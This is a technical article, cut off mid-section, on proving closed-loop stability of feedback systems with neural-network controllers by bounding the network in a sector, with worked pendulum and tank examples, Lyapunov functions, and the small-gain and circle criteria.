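# Treating a neural-network controller as a sector-bounded black box for closed-loop stability analysis

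## Feedback loops, neural controllers and stability

Control theory is the branch of engineering and mathematics that studies how to steer dynamical systems, for example to regulate the temperature of a building or the attitude of a drone. The plant is the system being steered. A controller reads sensors on the plant and computes a command, the command changes the plant's behavior, and the sensors measure the change for the controller's next computation. This loop is called feedback. The first requirement of a feedback loop is stability, which means roughly that the plant returns to its operating point after a disturbance, rather than drifting away or oscillating ever more widely.

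Control engineers have been interested in using neural networks as controllers since at least the late 1980s. Detailleur, Wahby and colleagues (2025), in *Contributions to Semialgebraic-Set-Based Stability Verification*, give two reasons: a large enough network can approximate any continuous control law, and running it takes little computation compared with solving an optimisation problem at every time step, so it fits on small embedded hardware. But Kretchmar (2000), in the doctoral dissertation *A Synthesis of Reinforcement Learning and Robust Control Theory*, described neural control as mostly an academic exercise, because industry wanted stability guarantees that nobody could give. *Region of Attraction Estimate Learning and Verification for Nonlinear Systems* (2025) still describes the lack of formal stability guarantees as the basic limitation of most learning-based controllers.

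One way to supply the missing stability proof is to treat the controller as a black box and assume only that its input-output graph lies between two straight lines through the origin. The proof must then show that the plant is stable under every controller that satisfies this assumption.

### A plant with two states

The state of a plant is a list of numbers that, together with the future inputs, fixes its future motion. For a pendulum two numbers are enough, the angle x1 and the angular velocity x2. Margellos (2025), in *C21 Nonlinear Systems*, a set of Oxford lecture notes, writes the motion of a pendulum with mass m, length l and friction constant d as

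x1' = x2
x2' = −(g/l) sin x1 − (d/m) x2

where the prime stands for the rate of change in time and x1 = 0 is the hanging position. An equilibrium is a state at which every rate of change is zero. The pendulum has two: hanging at rest, and balanced upright at rest (x1 = π). It is convenient to measure the state as a deviation from whichever equilibrium matters, so that the equilibrium sits at the origin.

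Take the upright one. Measured from there, gravity pushes the pendulum away from the origin, so the sine term changes sign. Add a motor that supplies a scaled torque u, replace sin x1 by x1 for small tilts, and choose units in which g/l and d/m are both 1:

x1' = x2
x2' = x1 − x2 + u

This is a linear plant in state-space form, x' = Ax + Bu, with a measured output y = Cx. Written row by row, the matrices are A = [0 1; 1 −1] and B = [0; 1], and C is [1 0] because the only sensor measures the angle. The simplest feedback is a fixed multiple of the measurement, such as u = −3y. Substituting it gives x2' = −2x1 − x2, so the closed loop is x' = Mx with M = [0 1; −2 −1].

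### Kinds of stability

An equilibrium at the origin is stable if, for every distance ε, there is a distance δ such that every state that starts within δ of the origin stays within ε of it. It is locally asymptotically stable if, in addition, every state that starts close enough converges to the origin. Its region of attraction is the set of all starting states that converge to it, and if that set is the whole state space, the equilibrium is globally asymptotically stable. A globally asymptotically stable loop can have only one equilibrium, because a state that started at a second one would stay there and not converge to the origin.

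Exponential stability also requires the state to approach the origin at a minimum rate. There must be positive constants K and α such that the distance from the origin at time t is at most K·e^(−αt) times the starting distance. The stability is locally exponential if this bound holds only for starting points near the origin, and globally exponential if it holds for every starting point.

For a linear loop x' = Mx, most of these distinctions disappear because asymptotic stability is always global and exponential. The solutions are built from terms e^(λt), one for each eigenvalue λ of M, and such a term decays to zero exactly when the real part of λ is negative. A matrix whose eigenvalues all have negative real part is called a Hurwitz matrix. A 2×2 matrix is Hurwitz exactly when its trace (the sum of the diagonal) is negative and its determinant is positive. The uncontrolled pendulum has determinant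 −1 and eigenvalues of about 0.62 and −1.62, and the positive eigenvalue corresponds to the pendulum falling over. With the feedback u = −3y, the trace is −1 and the determinant is 2, so the loop is stable.

The eigenvalues' real parts must be strictly negative to guarantee stability. Kretchmar's dissertation gives a looser rule, that a linear system is stable, in the weaker sense of staying nearby, if and only if no eigenvalue has a positive real part. The matrix [0 1; 0 0] is a counterexample because both its eigenvalues are zero, yet x1 grows steadily as long as x2 is not zero.

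### The network as a static map

A feedforward network computes its output in layers. Montazeri Hedesh and Siami (2024), in *Ensuring Both Positivity and Stability Using Sector-Bounded Nonlinearity*, write a controller with q hidden layers like this:

- ω(0) = y, the measurement;
- ν(i) = W(i)·ω(i−1) + b(i), for each layer i from 1 to q;
- ω(i) = φ(ν(i)), applied entry by entry;
- u = W(q+1)·ω(q) + b(q+1), the command.

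The matrices W(i) hold the weights and the vectors b(i) hold the biases; training fixes both. The activation function φ makes the network nonlinear. Without it, the layers would reduce to multiplying the input by one matrix and adding a constant vector. Two common choices are ReLU, which is max(0, v), and tanh, an S-shaped function that flattens at −1 and 1.

The network's output depends only on its current input, so the network is a static map u = π(y), and the plant holds all of the loop's state. A recurrent network is not static because it has its own state, and neither is a network that keeps learning while it controls. The biases affect the equilibrium x*, which must satisfy 0 = Ax* + Bπ(Cx*). If π(0) is not zero, the equilibrium is generally not at the origin, and the coordinates have to be shifted before the analysis.

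The smallest possible example, u = −0.3·tanh(10y), has one hidden neuron and no biases. For tiny angles, tanh(10y) is close to 10y, so this controller behaves like u = −3y. Its command never exceeds 0.3 in size, just as a weak motor's output would be limited.

### Where the eigenvalue test and simulation stop

The eigenvalue test applies to a nonlinear loop through the loop's linear approximation at the equilibrium. If the approximating matrix is Hurwitz, the equilibrium is locally asymptotically stable; if some eigenvalue has a positive real part, the equilibrium is unstable. Under the one-neuron controller, the approximation at upright is the matrix M from above, which is Hurwitz, so the upright equilibrium is locally asymptotically stable.

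But the motor contributes at most 0.3, while gravity contributes x1. The two balance when x1 = 0.3·tanh(10·x1), which happens at upright and at tilts of about 0.2985 radians, or 17 degrees, to either side. If the pendulum is released at rest from a tilt of 0.4, it falls, because the motor pulls back with just under 0.3 against a push of 0.4. The eigenvalues don't reflect this, since they depend on the controller only through its slope at zero. Margellos notes that, in general, the test gives no insight into the region of attraction.

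The test can also come back empty. Margellos's example is the pair x' = −x² and x' = x², which have the same linear approximation at zero, with eigenvalue zero. From a positive starting value x0, the first decays to zero, though only about as fast as 1/t, which is too slow to count as exponential. The second reaches infinity at time 1/x0. (From negative starting values the two swap roles.)

Simulation has the opposite weakness. It handles the full nonlinear loop but covers only the starting states that somebody tried. A thousand simulated releases at rest from tilts below 17 degrees would all return to upright, but they would not show what happens at 20. For two states and one neuron, the limit of the recoverable starting states can be calculated by hand, but with ten states and a few hundred neurons no one can see where to look for it.

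Detailleur and colleagues cite the result that deciding asymptotic stability is in general NP-hard even when the network in the loop has a single neuron. In *The stability of saturated linear dynamical systems is undecidable* (2001), Blondel, Bournez and colleagues proved that no algorithm can decide global asymptotic stability for every discrete-time system that multiplies its state by a matrix and then clips each entry. The same is true of continuous piecewise-affine systems with three states, and a linear plant under a ReLU network can be any system of that type. These worst-case results rule out a method that decides every case, but they allow methods that prove stability for some loops and leave the rest undecided.

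### Lyapunov functions

Most such methods look for a Lyapunov function, a function V of the state that is zero at the equilibrium, positive everywhere else, and decreasing along every motion of the loop. The rate of change V' follows from V and the right-hand side of x' = f(x), so one can check its sign at each state without solving the equations of motion. If V' is negative everywhere except at the equilibrium, and V grows without bound in every direction, the equilibrium is globally asymptotically stable. If V' is negative only in some neighbourhood of the equilibrium, then any bounded set of the form V ≤ c that fits inside the neighbourhood belongs to the region of attraction, because V decreases along any motion that starts in the set and the state therefore cannot leave it.

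Energy is a natural first guess for a Lyapunov function, but it is not always enough. For the hanging pendulum with friction, Margellos computes that the energy changes at the rate −d·l²·x2². This rate is never positive, which proves stability, but it is zero whenever the pendulum is momentarily still, so proving convergence requires an additional argument.

For linear loops a quadratic function works. With the pendulum held upright by u = −3y, take

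V = 7x1² + 2x1x2 + 3x2² = 6x1² + (x1 + x2)² + 2x2².

The second form shows that V is positive away from the origin. When we differentiate V and substitute x1' = x2 and x2' = −2x1 − x2, the cross terms cancel and V' = −4(x1² + x2²). The linear loop is therefore globally stable, as the eigenvalues already showed.

The same V also gives a set of starting states that all return to upright, which the eigenvalues could not. The one-neuron command can be written as −k·x1, where k is 3 at tiny tilts and shrinks as the tanh flattens. V decreases as long as k stays above roughly 2.04, and k stays above that value throughout the set V ≤ 0.1. Every start in that set therefore returns to upright, including releases at rest from tilts of up to almost 7 degrees. The true limit for releases at rest is 17 degrees, so the proof is correct but covers well under half of the true range. Such a gap is typical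 of this kind of argument, and control engineers call it conservatism.

A linear function can serve as well, provided the state never goes negative. Picture two leaking tanks with contents x1 and x2. Each loses liquid at twice its content per unit of time, half of it to the other tank and half to the floor:

x1' = −2x1 + x2
x2' = x1 − 2x2

The total liquid, V = x1 + x2, satisfies V' = −x1 − x2 = −V, so it decays exactly as e^(−t). V is useful here because tank contents are never negative, whereas on the whole plane V would be negative for some states. The equations preserve this property, since when x1 reaches zero, its rate of change is x2, which cannot be negative.

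What makes this work is that the matrix [−2 1; 1 −2] has no negative entry off the diagonal. Such a matrix is a Metzler matrix, and x' = Mx keeps nonnegative states nonnegative exactly when M is Metzler. If M is Hurwitz as well, there is always a vector v with positive entries for which every entry of vᵀM is negative, a fact that Montazeri Hedesh and Siami rely on. Then V = vᵀx is a linear Lyapunov function. The two properties are independent of each other:

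| Matrix | Eigenvalues | Hurwitz | Metzler |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| [−2 1; 1 −2] (the tanks) | −1 and −3 | yes | yes |
| [0 1; −2 −1] (pendulum with u = −3y) | −0.5 ± 1.32i | yes | no |
| [0 1; 1 −1] (pendulum with no control) | 0.62 and −1.62 | no | yes |
| [0 1; −2 1] | 0.5 ± 1.32i | no | no |

No feedback of the form u = −ky makes the upright pendulum's closed-loop matrix both Metzler and Hurwitz. The matrix is [0 1; 1−k −1], which is Metzler only for k ≤ 1 and Hurwitz only for k > 1.

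Every stable loop has a Lyapunov function, but there is no general method for finding one for nonlinear systems. Recent work trains a second neural network to be the Lyapunov function. Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperlyve*, stress that a network that meets the conditions at all the sampled points may still violate them in between, so the candidate needs a separate proof. Their program divides the domain into regions on which the candidate is affine and checks each one against the exact dynamics, leaving out only a tiny box around the origin. It took 11 seconds to find and certify a function for an inverted pendulum under a controller with two layers of six neurons, and about 53 minutes for a two-jointed robot arm with four states under a controller with four layers of 64. This is real progress, though limited to bounded domains and small plants. They also prove that checking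 a candidate of this type is co-NP-complete, so the computing time can grow very quickly in bad cases. The problem has also become a standard test for verification software. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) includes a benchmark on Lyapunov stability for a quadrotor in two dimensions, although its proposers replaced the quadrotor's equations with a shallow ReLU network trained to imitate them.

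### From Lur'e to neural control

The black-box approach is much older than neural controllers. In the 1940s A. I. Lur'e and V. N. Postnikov studied a linear system in feedback with a single, imperfectly known nonlinear component. Their work led to what is now called the Lur'e problem, or the problem of absolute stability, which is to find conditions on the linear part that guarantee the loop is stable for every nonlinear component within given limits.

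Researchers, largely a group in Leuven, began describing neural networks this way in the 1990s. Suykens and Vandewalle (1995), in *Global asymptotic stability criteria for multilayer recurrent neural networks*, treated a network as a chain of alternating linear and static nonlinear maps, with each nonlinear map confined to a sector, the region between two lines through the origin. Suykens, Vandewalle and De Moor (1999), in *Lur'e systems with multilayer perceptron and recurrent neural networks*, considered a Lur'e system whose nonlinear component is itself a multilayer network. They gave sufficient conditions for absolute stability as matrix inequalities, which a designer could also impose during training. Bendtsen and Trangbaek (2001), in *Comments on "Lur'e systems with multilayer perceptron and recurrent neural networks"*, pointed out that some of the claims and expressions in the 1999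 paper were incorrect.

Kretchmar approached the problem from reinforcement learning, where a controller improves by trial and error and may try unstable behaviour while learning. He kept an ordinary linear controller in the loop and let the network add a correction to its command. For the proof, he replaced each tanh unit with an uncertain element confined to a sector and added further uncertainty to cover weights that change during learning. He then applied two existing tests from robust control, the theory of controllers that tolerate errors in the plant model. The Matlab implementation of one test formally allowed only linear, time-invariant uncertainty, but tanh units are nonlinear. Kretchmar acknowledged this, kept that test as a practical indicator, and relied on the other for the strict guarantee.

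In Kretchmar's method, each neuron gets its own sector and the weights stay in the calculation. Montazeri Hedesh and Siami use a single sector for the entire network, from measurement to command, so the whole controller takes the place of Lur'e's unknown component. This is somewhat odd, because an engineer who has trained a network knows every parameter in it. Detailleur and colleagues raise a similar objection about individual activation functions. Robust control usually treats a nonlinear component as only approximately known, but the formula of an activation function is known exactly.

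## Replacing the network by a sector

To replace Lur'e's unknown component with a whole network, we first separate the loop into two blocks, the linear plant and the network, which exchange only the measurement y and the command u. After shifting coordinates if necessary so that π(0) = 0, we find two slopes, γ1 and γ2, such that the command always lies between γ1·y and γ2·y. The proof then uses only A, B, C and the two slopes.

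### Three tanks and two neurons

Montazeri Hedesh, Wafi and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Stability Analysis of Positive Lur'e System with Neural Network Feedback*, try out their method on a plant with three states, one command and one measurement:

A = [−5 3 1; 2 −5 1; 3 1 −4].

The command acts on the three states through the column B = [0.5; 1; 0.4], and the sensor weights them by the row C = [0.3 1 1].

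The matrix A can describe three connected tanks, each losing liquid at a rate proportional to its content. Per unit of content and time, tank 1 sends 2 units to tank 2 and 3 to tank 3. Tank 2 sends 3 units to tank 1 and 1 to tank 3, and leaks 1. Tank 3 sends 1 unit to each of the other tanks and leaks 2. A positive command pumps liquid into all three tanks, a negative command draws it out, and the sensor measures the weighted total 0.3x1 + x2 + x3. The eigenvalues of A are about −1.10, −5.55 and −7.35, so the tanks drain even without control.

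Montazeri Hedesh and colleagues control this plant with a network that they trained on data from a fixed-gain controller. A network small enough to check by hand is

π(y) = −0.4·ReLU(y) + 0.2·ReLU(y − 1).

It has one hidden layer with two neurons. Both have input weight 1, their biases are 0 and −1, and their output weights are −0.4 and 0.2. For measurements between 0 and 1, the neuron with bias −1 outputs zero, so π(y) = −0.4y. Above 1 both neurons are active, and

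π(y) = −0.4y + 0.2(y − 1) = −0.2y − 0.2.

Dividing by y gives π(y)/y = −0.2 − 0.2/y. This ratio equals −0.4 at y = 1 and rises towards −0.2 as y grows, without reaching it. So for y ≥ 0 the graph of π lies between the lines −0.4y and −0.2y. No narrower pair of lines through the origin contains the graph, so the tight sector is [−0.4, −0.2].

### The sector condition

In general, a controller with one measurement and one command lies in the sector [γ1, γ2] if

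γ1·y ≤ π(y) ≤ γ2·y for every y ≥ 0.

For negative y the two lines change places, and the inequalities have to change with them. Yin, Seiler and Arcak (2020), in *Stability Analysis using Quadratic Constraints for Systems with Neural Network Controllers*, use a form that works for both signs:

(π(y) − γ1·y)·(γ2·y − π(y)) ≥ 0.

The product is nonnegative exactly when π(y) lies between the two lines, whichever is on top. Over all real y, the two-neuron controller has the wider sector [−0.4, 0], because its output is zero for every negative measurement. The narrower sector is enough because the tanks never hold a negative amount. Under any command in [−0.4, −0.2], an empty tank receives more from the other two than the controller draws out of it.

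Sign conventions cause a lot of confusion in this literature. Many textbooks write u = −φ(y), and in that convention the same controller has the sector [0.2, 0.4].

ReLU and tanh satisfy the condition too. ReLU(v)/v is 1 for positive v and 0 for negative v, so ReLU lies in [0, 1]. Tanh has slope 1 at zero and a smaller, positive slope everywhere else, so tanh(v) has the same sign as v and is never larger in size. The ratio tanh(v)/v is close to 1 near v = 0 and falls towards 0 as v grows in size, so tanh also lies in [0, 1]. The sigmoid 1/(1 + e^(−v)) lies in no sector because it equals 0.5 at v = 0, where both lines pass through zero. Knowing the neurons' sectors does not immediately give the network's sector. Both ReLUs in the two-neuron controller lie in [0, 1], but the controller's own sector depends on how the weights combine them.

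Drummond, Guiver and Turner point out in *Aizerman Conjectures for a class of multivariate positive systems* that every function in a sector also belongs to any wider sector containing it. An engineer who is unsure of the slopes can therefore choose a wider sector. Using [−0.5, 0] for the two-neuron controller would still give a valid proof if the plant passes the test for that sector. Choosing too narrow a sector is not safe. The controller leaves the sector [−0.4, −0.25] as soon as y exceeds 4, so a proof for that sector would not cover it.

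A narrower sector, called a local sector, can be valid if the measurement stays within a known range. For y up to 5, the two-neuron controller lies in the sector [−0.4, −0.24]. Yin and colleagues give the local sector for tanh on the interval from −v to v as [tanh(v)/v, 1], which is about [0.76, 1] for v = 1. A proof based on a local sector holds only for motions that stay within the range. Montazeri Hedesh, Wafi and Siami (2025), in *Local Stability and Region of Attraction Analysis for Neural Network Feedback Systems*, warn that a motion can start inside the range and leave it before it converges.

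For the pendulum under u = −0.3·tanh(10y), a sector-based stability proof must use a local sector. The sector over all tilts is [−3, 0], which includes the feedback u = −0.5y, and the pendulum falls under that feedback. For tilts of up to 7 degrees, the sector is about [−3, −2.06]. The earlier proof that every state with V ≤ 0.1 returns to upright relied only on this local sector, not on any other property of the tanh.

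With several measurements and several commands, γ1 and γ2 become matrices. Drummond and colleagues consider a function Φ(y, t) that takes p measurements to m commands and may also change with time. It lies in the sector [γ1, γ2], where γ1 and γ2 have m rows and p columns and γ1 ≤ γ2 entry by entry, if

γ1·y ≤ Φ(y, t) ≤ γ2·y for every y ≥ 0 and every t ≥ 0,

again entry by entry. Suppose a network reads two measurements and sets one valve, and its command always lies between −0.5y1 − 0.2y2 and −0.1y1. Then γ1 = [−0.5 −0.2] and γ2 = [−0.1 0]. The lines have become planes through the origin.

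This definition is restricted to nonnegative measurements because the lower plane can otherwise rise above the upper one. In the valve example, at y1 = 0, y2 = −1, the lower plane has height 0.2 and the upper plane has height 0, so no command could lie between them. Swapping the two lines fixes the problem when there is only one measurement, but with more than one, the planes cross at different places for different pairs of signs, so no single swap works.

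### Why the weights drop out

The proof can do without the weights because the stability theorem has the form "for every function in the sector". Drummond and colleagues prove, under conditions on A, B, C and the slopes, that the loop is exponentially stable from every nonnegative starting state for every Φ in the sector. The function Φ enters their proof only through the sector inequalities. With B, C and x nonnegative, for instance, the upper inequality gives

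x' = Ax + BΦ(Cx, t) ≤ (A + Bγ2C)x,

and the right-hand side no longer contains Φ.

A consequence is that two networks with the same sector always get the same verdict. Take a controller with three neurons:

π3(y) = −0.4·ReLU(y) + 0.4·ReLU(y − 1) − 0.2·ReLU(y − 2).

It agrees with the two-neuron controller up to y = 1. Its command stays at −0.4 for y between 1 and 2, and equals −0.2y from y = 2 onwards.

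| y | two neurons: π(y) | two neurons: π(y)/y | three neurons: π3(y) | three neurons: π3(y)/y |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | −0.2 | −0.4 | −0.2 | −0.4 |
| 1 | −0.4 | −0.4 | −0.4 | −0.4 |
| 1.5 | −0.5 | −0.333 | −0.4 | −0.267 |
| 2 | −0.6 | −0.3 | −0.4 | −0.2 |
| 5 | −1.2 | −0.24 | −1.0 | −0.2 |
| 20 | −4.2 | −0.21 | −4.0 | −0.2 |

The two controllers have different sizes, weights and commands, but both have the tight sector [−0.4, −0.2], so a sector test gives the same result for both. It also gives that result for the plain gain u = −0.3y if that gain is assigned the same sector. Since Φ may depend on time, an operator can load new weights at scheduled times without redoing the stability proof, provided every version stays in the sector.

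The stability test takes the sector's slopes as given. Whether the loop is stable for every controller in [−0.4, −0.2] depends on the plant, regardless of which network is in use. Applying the result to a particular network also requires showing that the network lies in that sector, either from its weights or from its inputs and outputs. For the two-neuron controller, the justification above used the formula, including the weights and biases.

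Montazeri Hedesh and colleagues write that their method for refining a sector requires "no knowledge of the NN parameters (weights, biases)", but the sector they start from comes from a formula that multiplies the network's weight matrices together and assumes all biases are zero.

### Conditions on the controller and the loop

The controller has to be static, but delays in real hardware can violate this even when the network is feedforward. If a processor takes 20 milliseconds to evaluate the network, the command depends on an old measurement. Montazeri and Siami (2025) include such delays in the plant's equations in *Delay-Independent Safe Control with Neural Networks*, so the network itself remains static.

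The loop must also be well-posed, meaning that exactly one trajectory starts from each state. Standard theory guarantees this if π is Lipschitz on every bounded set, as ReLU and tanh networks are. The sector also limits the command to at most a constant multiple of |y|, so the state cannot reach infinity in finite time, as solutions of x' = x² can.

These guarantees depend on there being no feedthrough, which is an immediate effect of the command on the measurement. An accelerometer on a motorised cart has feedthrough, because the motor's force changes the reading at once. The measurement is then y = Cx + Du with D not zero, so the loop has to satisfy y = Cx + Dπ(y), which has y on both sides. *Well-posedness of Lur'e systems with feedthrough* (Guiver and Logemann, 2025) shows that conditions that suffice when D = 0 may not suffice with feedthrough, and gives conditions under which the equation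 can still be solved.

Even the two-neuron controller can produce both kinds of failure. With D = −2.5 and Cx = 0, every y between 0 and 1 solves the equation, so the measurement is not determined. With D = −5 and any positive Cx, no y solves it. The tank plant has D = 0, so neither failure occurs there.

The remaining condition is π(0) = 0. At y = 0 the sector condition becomes 0 ≤ π(0) ≤ 0, so a controller with a nonzero output at zero lies in no sector, however wide. Suppose the two-neuron controller had an output bias of 0.1. At y = 0.001 its command would be about 0.1, or 100 times the measurement, and the ratio would grow without limit as y approached zero.

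The network can have nonzero biases as long as they have no effect on its output at y = 0. The two-neuron controller has a bias of −1 on one neuron, but ReLU(−1) = 0, so this bias has no effect at y = 0. Montazeri Hedesh and Siami set all biases to zero, which is sufficient for ReLU and tanh networks but not necessary.

If π(0) is not zero but the loop has an equilibrium x*, a shift of coordinates repairs the sector. Write y* = Cx* and subtract the equilibrium equation 0 = Ax* + Bπ(y*) from the equation of the loop:

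(x − x*)' = A(x − x*) + B[π(y) − π(y*)].

In deviations from the equilibrium, the loop has the same plant and a new controller, π*(r) = π(y* + r) − π(y*), where r = y − y* is the deviation of the measurement. This controller satisfies π*(0) = 0. Yin and colleagues apply the same shift to each neuron, using bounding lines that pass through the neuron's equilibrium value instead of the origin.

For the tanks, a constant command u holds the measurement at about 1.40u. With the output bias of 0.1, the equilibrium satisfies y* = 1.40·(0.1 − 0.4y*), which gives y* ≈ 0.09 and a command of about 0.064. Measured from this equilibrium, the controller again starts as −0.4r, but it now bends at r ≈ 0.91 instead of 1. Its tight sector for r ≥ 0 is still [−0.4, −0.2].

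The repair has two drawbacks. After the shift, "nonnegative" means "at or above the equilibrium", so a proof restricted to nonnegative states no longer covers tanks that start emptier than x*. The shift also depends on the plant, because the factor 1.40 comes from A, B and C. If the real plant differs from the model, the equilibrium moves and the shifted controller changes with it. Talukder and Kumar (2021), in *Robust Stability of Neural Network-controlled Nonlinear Systems with Parametric Variability*, assume that the equilibrium stays put when the plant's parameters vary, and describe this as standard in the literature. If π(0) = 0 from the start, the assumption holds for a linear plant, because the origin is then an equilibrium for every A.

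Sometimes there is no equilibrium to shift to. For example, a tank with no drain and an inflow of 0.1 + ReLU(y) fills up forever. *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems* (Wang, Seiler and colleagues, 2026) avoids the problem by checking whether pairs of motions approach each other. This requires no equilibrium, but it doesn't guarantee that the motions settle at a point. The paper gives a counterexample in which they don't, and needs an extra assumption to rule it out.

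Montazeri and Siami also absorb biases directly into a sector by keeping the measurement y away from zero. If y lies between 0.5 and 5, a bias of 0.1 lies between 0.02y and 0.2y. The upper slope grows as the lower end of the range approaches zero, and reaches 10 when that end is 0.01. A motion that converges to the origin must leave any such range, so this kind of sector cannot be used to prove convergence all the way to the origin.

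### What the two slopes leave out

A sector does not preserve the network's shape or smoothness, and the closed loop must be stable for every function in the sector. The pendulum's motor never supplies more than 0.3, but the sector [−3, 0] contains u = −3y, which has no limit. It also contains −0.3y + 0.1y·sin(1000y), which oscillates rapidly yet lies in the narrower sector [−0.4, −0.2].

When a network outputs several commands, replacing it by a sector also loses the relation between them. Suppose a network moves liquid from one tank to another by setting u1 = f(y) and u2 = −f(y), with f in the sector [0, 1]. The two commands always sum to zero. The entry-by-entry sector puts u1 between 0 and y and u2 between −y and 0, so it also contains u1 = y, u2 = 0, which adds liquid to one tank without removing any from the other. A plant that is stable only because the commands balance would fail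 the test.

Many papers on neural control use a Lipschitz constant where others use a sector, and the two are easy to mix up. A Lipschitz constant L bounds the difference between the outputs at any two points:

|π(y1) − π(y2)| ≤ L·|y1 − y2| for every y1 and y2.

A sector bounds each output only relative to the output at zero. If π(0) = 0, setting y2 = 0 in the Lipschitz inequality gives |π(y)| ≤ L·|y|, so a Lipschitz constant L implies the sector [−L, L]. Every ReLU or tanh network has a Lipschitz constant, so any such network with π(0) = 0 lies in some finite sector.

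The implied sector can be much too wide. The two-neuron controller has L = 0.4, so the implied sector is [−0.4, 0.4], which includes controllers that pump liquid in when the tanks are too full. Wang and colleagues make a related complaint that reducing the network to one global gain in a proof loses information about how the network and the plant interact.

Talukder and Kumar recover some of this by splitting the controller into a fixed gain and a neural correction, and bounding only the correction. If the fixed gain for the two-neuron controller is −0.3y, the correction has slope −0.1 for 0 ≤ y ≤ 1 and slope 0.1 for y > 1. Its Lipschitz constant is therefore 0.1, and adding the gain back gives exactly [−0.4, −0.2]. Their certificate holds for every correction that satisfies the Lipschitz bound and is zero at the origin, so this stability argument also does not use the weights themselves.

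The converse does not hold. Near y = 1, the slope of −0.3y + 0.1y·sin(1000y) swings between about −100 and 100, and a change of 0.003 in the measurement can change the command by 0.2. The function's sector reflects neither fact. Drummond, Guiver and Turner (2025), in *A note on incremental stability of externally positive Lurie systems*, bound the signed difference quotient (π(y1) − π(y2))/(y1 − y2) from below and above. For y ≥ 0, the two-neuron controller satisfies this condition with the bounds −0.4 and −0.2, but the three-neuron controller needs −0.4 and 0 because of its flat stretch. The condition therefore distinguishes two controllers that a sector test treats as identical.

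Software for verifying networks usually computes an interval that contains all outputs for a given range of inputs, rather than a sector. For y between 0 and 5, for example, the two-neuron controller's command lies between −1.2 and 0. Montazeri Hedesh and Siami object that such an interval has no explicit connection to the input. It allows a command of −1.2 even when the measurement is almost zero, which would keep pushing the plant away from its equilibrium.

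## Stability tests that use only the sector

The small-gain theorem, the circle criterion and the Popov criterion are stability tests from around 1960 that engineers still use. They require only the plant and the two slopes of the sector. All three compare the sector with the plant's response to sinusoids.

If the matrix A is Hurwitz and the plant's input is u = cos(ωt), the measurement settles into a cosine of the same frequency ω. Its amplitude is |G(iω)| and its phase shift is the angle of G(iω), where G(s) = C(sI − A)⁻¹B is the transfer function. For the three tanks, G(0) is about 1.40, so a constant command eventually changes the measurement by about 1.40 times the command, and no other frequency gives a larger amplitude.

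These tests do not use the fact that tanks hold nonnegative amounts. The sector condition must therefore hold for both positive and negative measurements, so the tests use the two-neuron controller's wider sector, [−0.4, 0].

### The small-gain theorem

Let A be Hurwitz, let g be the largest value of |G(iω)| over all frequencies, and let the controller lie in the symmetric sector [−k, k], so that |π(y)| ≤ k·|y|. If g·k < 1, the loop's state converges to the origin from any starting point. Zames (1966), in *On the input-output stability of time-varying nonlinear feedback systems Part one*, proved a more general version, in which both blocks of the loop may be nonlinear and change with time.

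The proof uses the size ‖y‖ of a signal y, defined as the square root of the integral of its square. The plant amplifies by at most g, so ‖y‖ ≤ g‖u‖ + c, where c depends on the starting state. The controller amplifies by at most k, so ‖u‖ ≤ k‖y‖. When gk < 1, combining the two gives ‖y‖ ≤ c/(1 − gk). (A careful proof does this on a finite time interval first, because otherwise both sides could be infinite.) Both signals therefore have finite size, and a plant with a Hurwitz A comes to rest when its input has finite size. The controller may change with time, since the proof uses only the bound k.

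For the tanks and the two-neuron controller, g·k is 1.40 × 0.4 = 0.56, so the loop is stable. But the tank plant is too easy a case to show how the tests differ. The real part of its G(iω) is positive at every frequency, so the circle criterion certifies [−k, 0] for every k.

A harder plant is G(s) = 1/(s+1)³, which describes three tanks in a row:

x1' = −x1 + u
x2' = x1 − x2
x3' = x2 − x3, y = x3.

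The controller fills or drains the first tank, but the sensor reads the third, so every correction reaches the sensor late. If we write the controller π as u = −φ(y), then π lies in the sector [−k, 0] exactly when φ lies in [0, k].

The benchmark for sector tests is the constant gain u = −ky, for which the closed-loop eigenvalues solve (s+1)³ = −k. One eigenvalue is real and negative, and the other two have real part −1 + k^(1/3)/2, which is negative exactly when k < 8. At k = 8 the pair sits at ±i√3 and the loop oscillates without decaying. No sector test can certify [0, 8], because that sector contains φ(y) = 8y.

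The small-gain theorem certifies the sector [−k, k] for every k below 1, because |G(iω)| = (1+ω²)^(−3/2) peaks at 1 when ω = 0. This bound is exact for the symmetric sector, since [−1, 1] contains u = y, which puts a closed-loop eigenvalue at zero. It is an eighth of the limit that constant gains suggest because widening [−k, 0] to [−k, k] admits controllers that fill an overfull tank.

### The circle criterion

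The remedy is to centre the sector before applying the small-gain theorem, which is how Teel, Georgiou and colleagues (2011), in *Input–Output Stability*, explain the circle criterion. Let m be the midpoint of the sector [γ1, γ2] and r half its width. Then π(y) = my + ρ(y), where the remainder satisfies |ρ(y)| ≤ r·|y|. Move the linear part my into the plant, whose matrix becomes A + mBC and whose transfer function becomes G/(1 − mG). The small-gain theorem now gives the circle criterion: the loop is stable if A + mBC is Hurwitz and

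r·|G(iω)| < |1 − m·G(iω)| at every frequency, with a margin that does not shrink to zero.

For the sector [−k, 0], m is −k/2 and r is k/2. Squaring both sides cancels the terms in |G|², and what remains is

Re G(iω) > −1/k.

In the example, Re G(iω) = (1 − 3ω²)/(1+ω²)³. Its derivative with respect to ω² is zero at ω = 1, where the real part reaches its minimum of −2/8 = −1/4. The circle criterion therefore certifies stability for every k below 4. The criterion also applies when φ changes with time, because the small-gain theorem applies in that case.

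The circle criterion is named after a disc in the complex plane. If φ lies in [α, β] with α > 0, the curve traced by G(iω) must stay out of the disc whose diameter runs from −1/α to −1/β. The plant may be unstable, provided the curve winds counterclockwise around the disc once for every unstable eigenvalue. Teel and colleagues apply this criterion to G(s) = 175/((s−1)(s+4)²), which has one unstable eigenvalue, and certify the sector [−0.372, −0.214] for π. Constant gains stabilise that plant over a wider range, from about −0.41 to −0.09.

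Several people arrived at the criterion independently. According to *The birth of the global stability theory* (Kuznetsov, Lobachev and colleagues, 2021), E. N. Rosenwasser submitted a version in July 1962 and V. A. Yakubovich submitted another that September. Both worked with Lyapunov functions. In *A Frequency-Domain Condition for the Stability of Feedback Systems* (1964), Sandberg, at Bell Laboratories, used input-output methods to treat a loop with one time-varying nonlinear element. Zames used the name "circle theorem" in the second part of his 1966 paper.

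### The matrix inequality and the lemma that links it to frequencies

The Lyapunov route starts from V = xᵀPx with an unknown symmetric matrix P. V has to decrease for every command that the sector allows, that is, whenever (u − γ1·y)(γ2·y − u) ≥ 0. It is enough that

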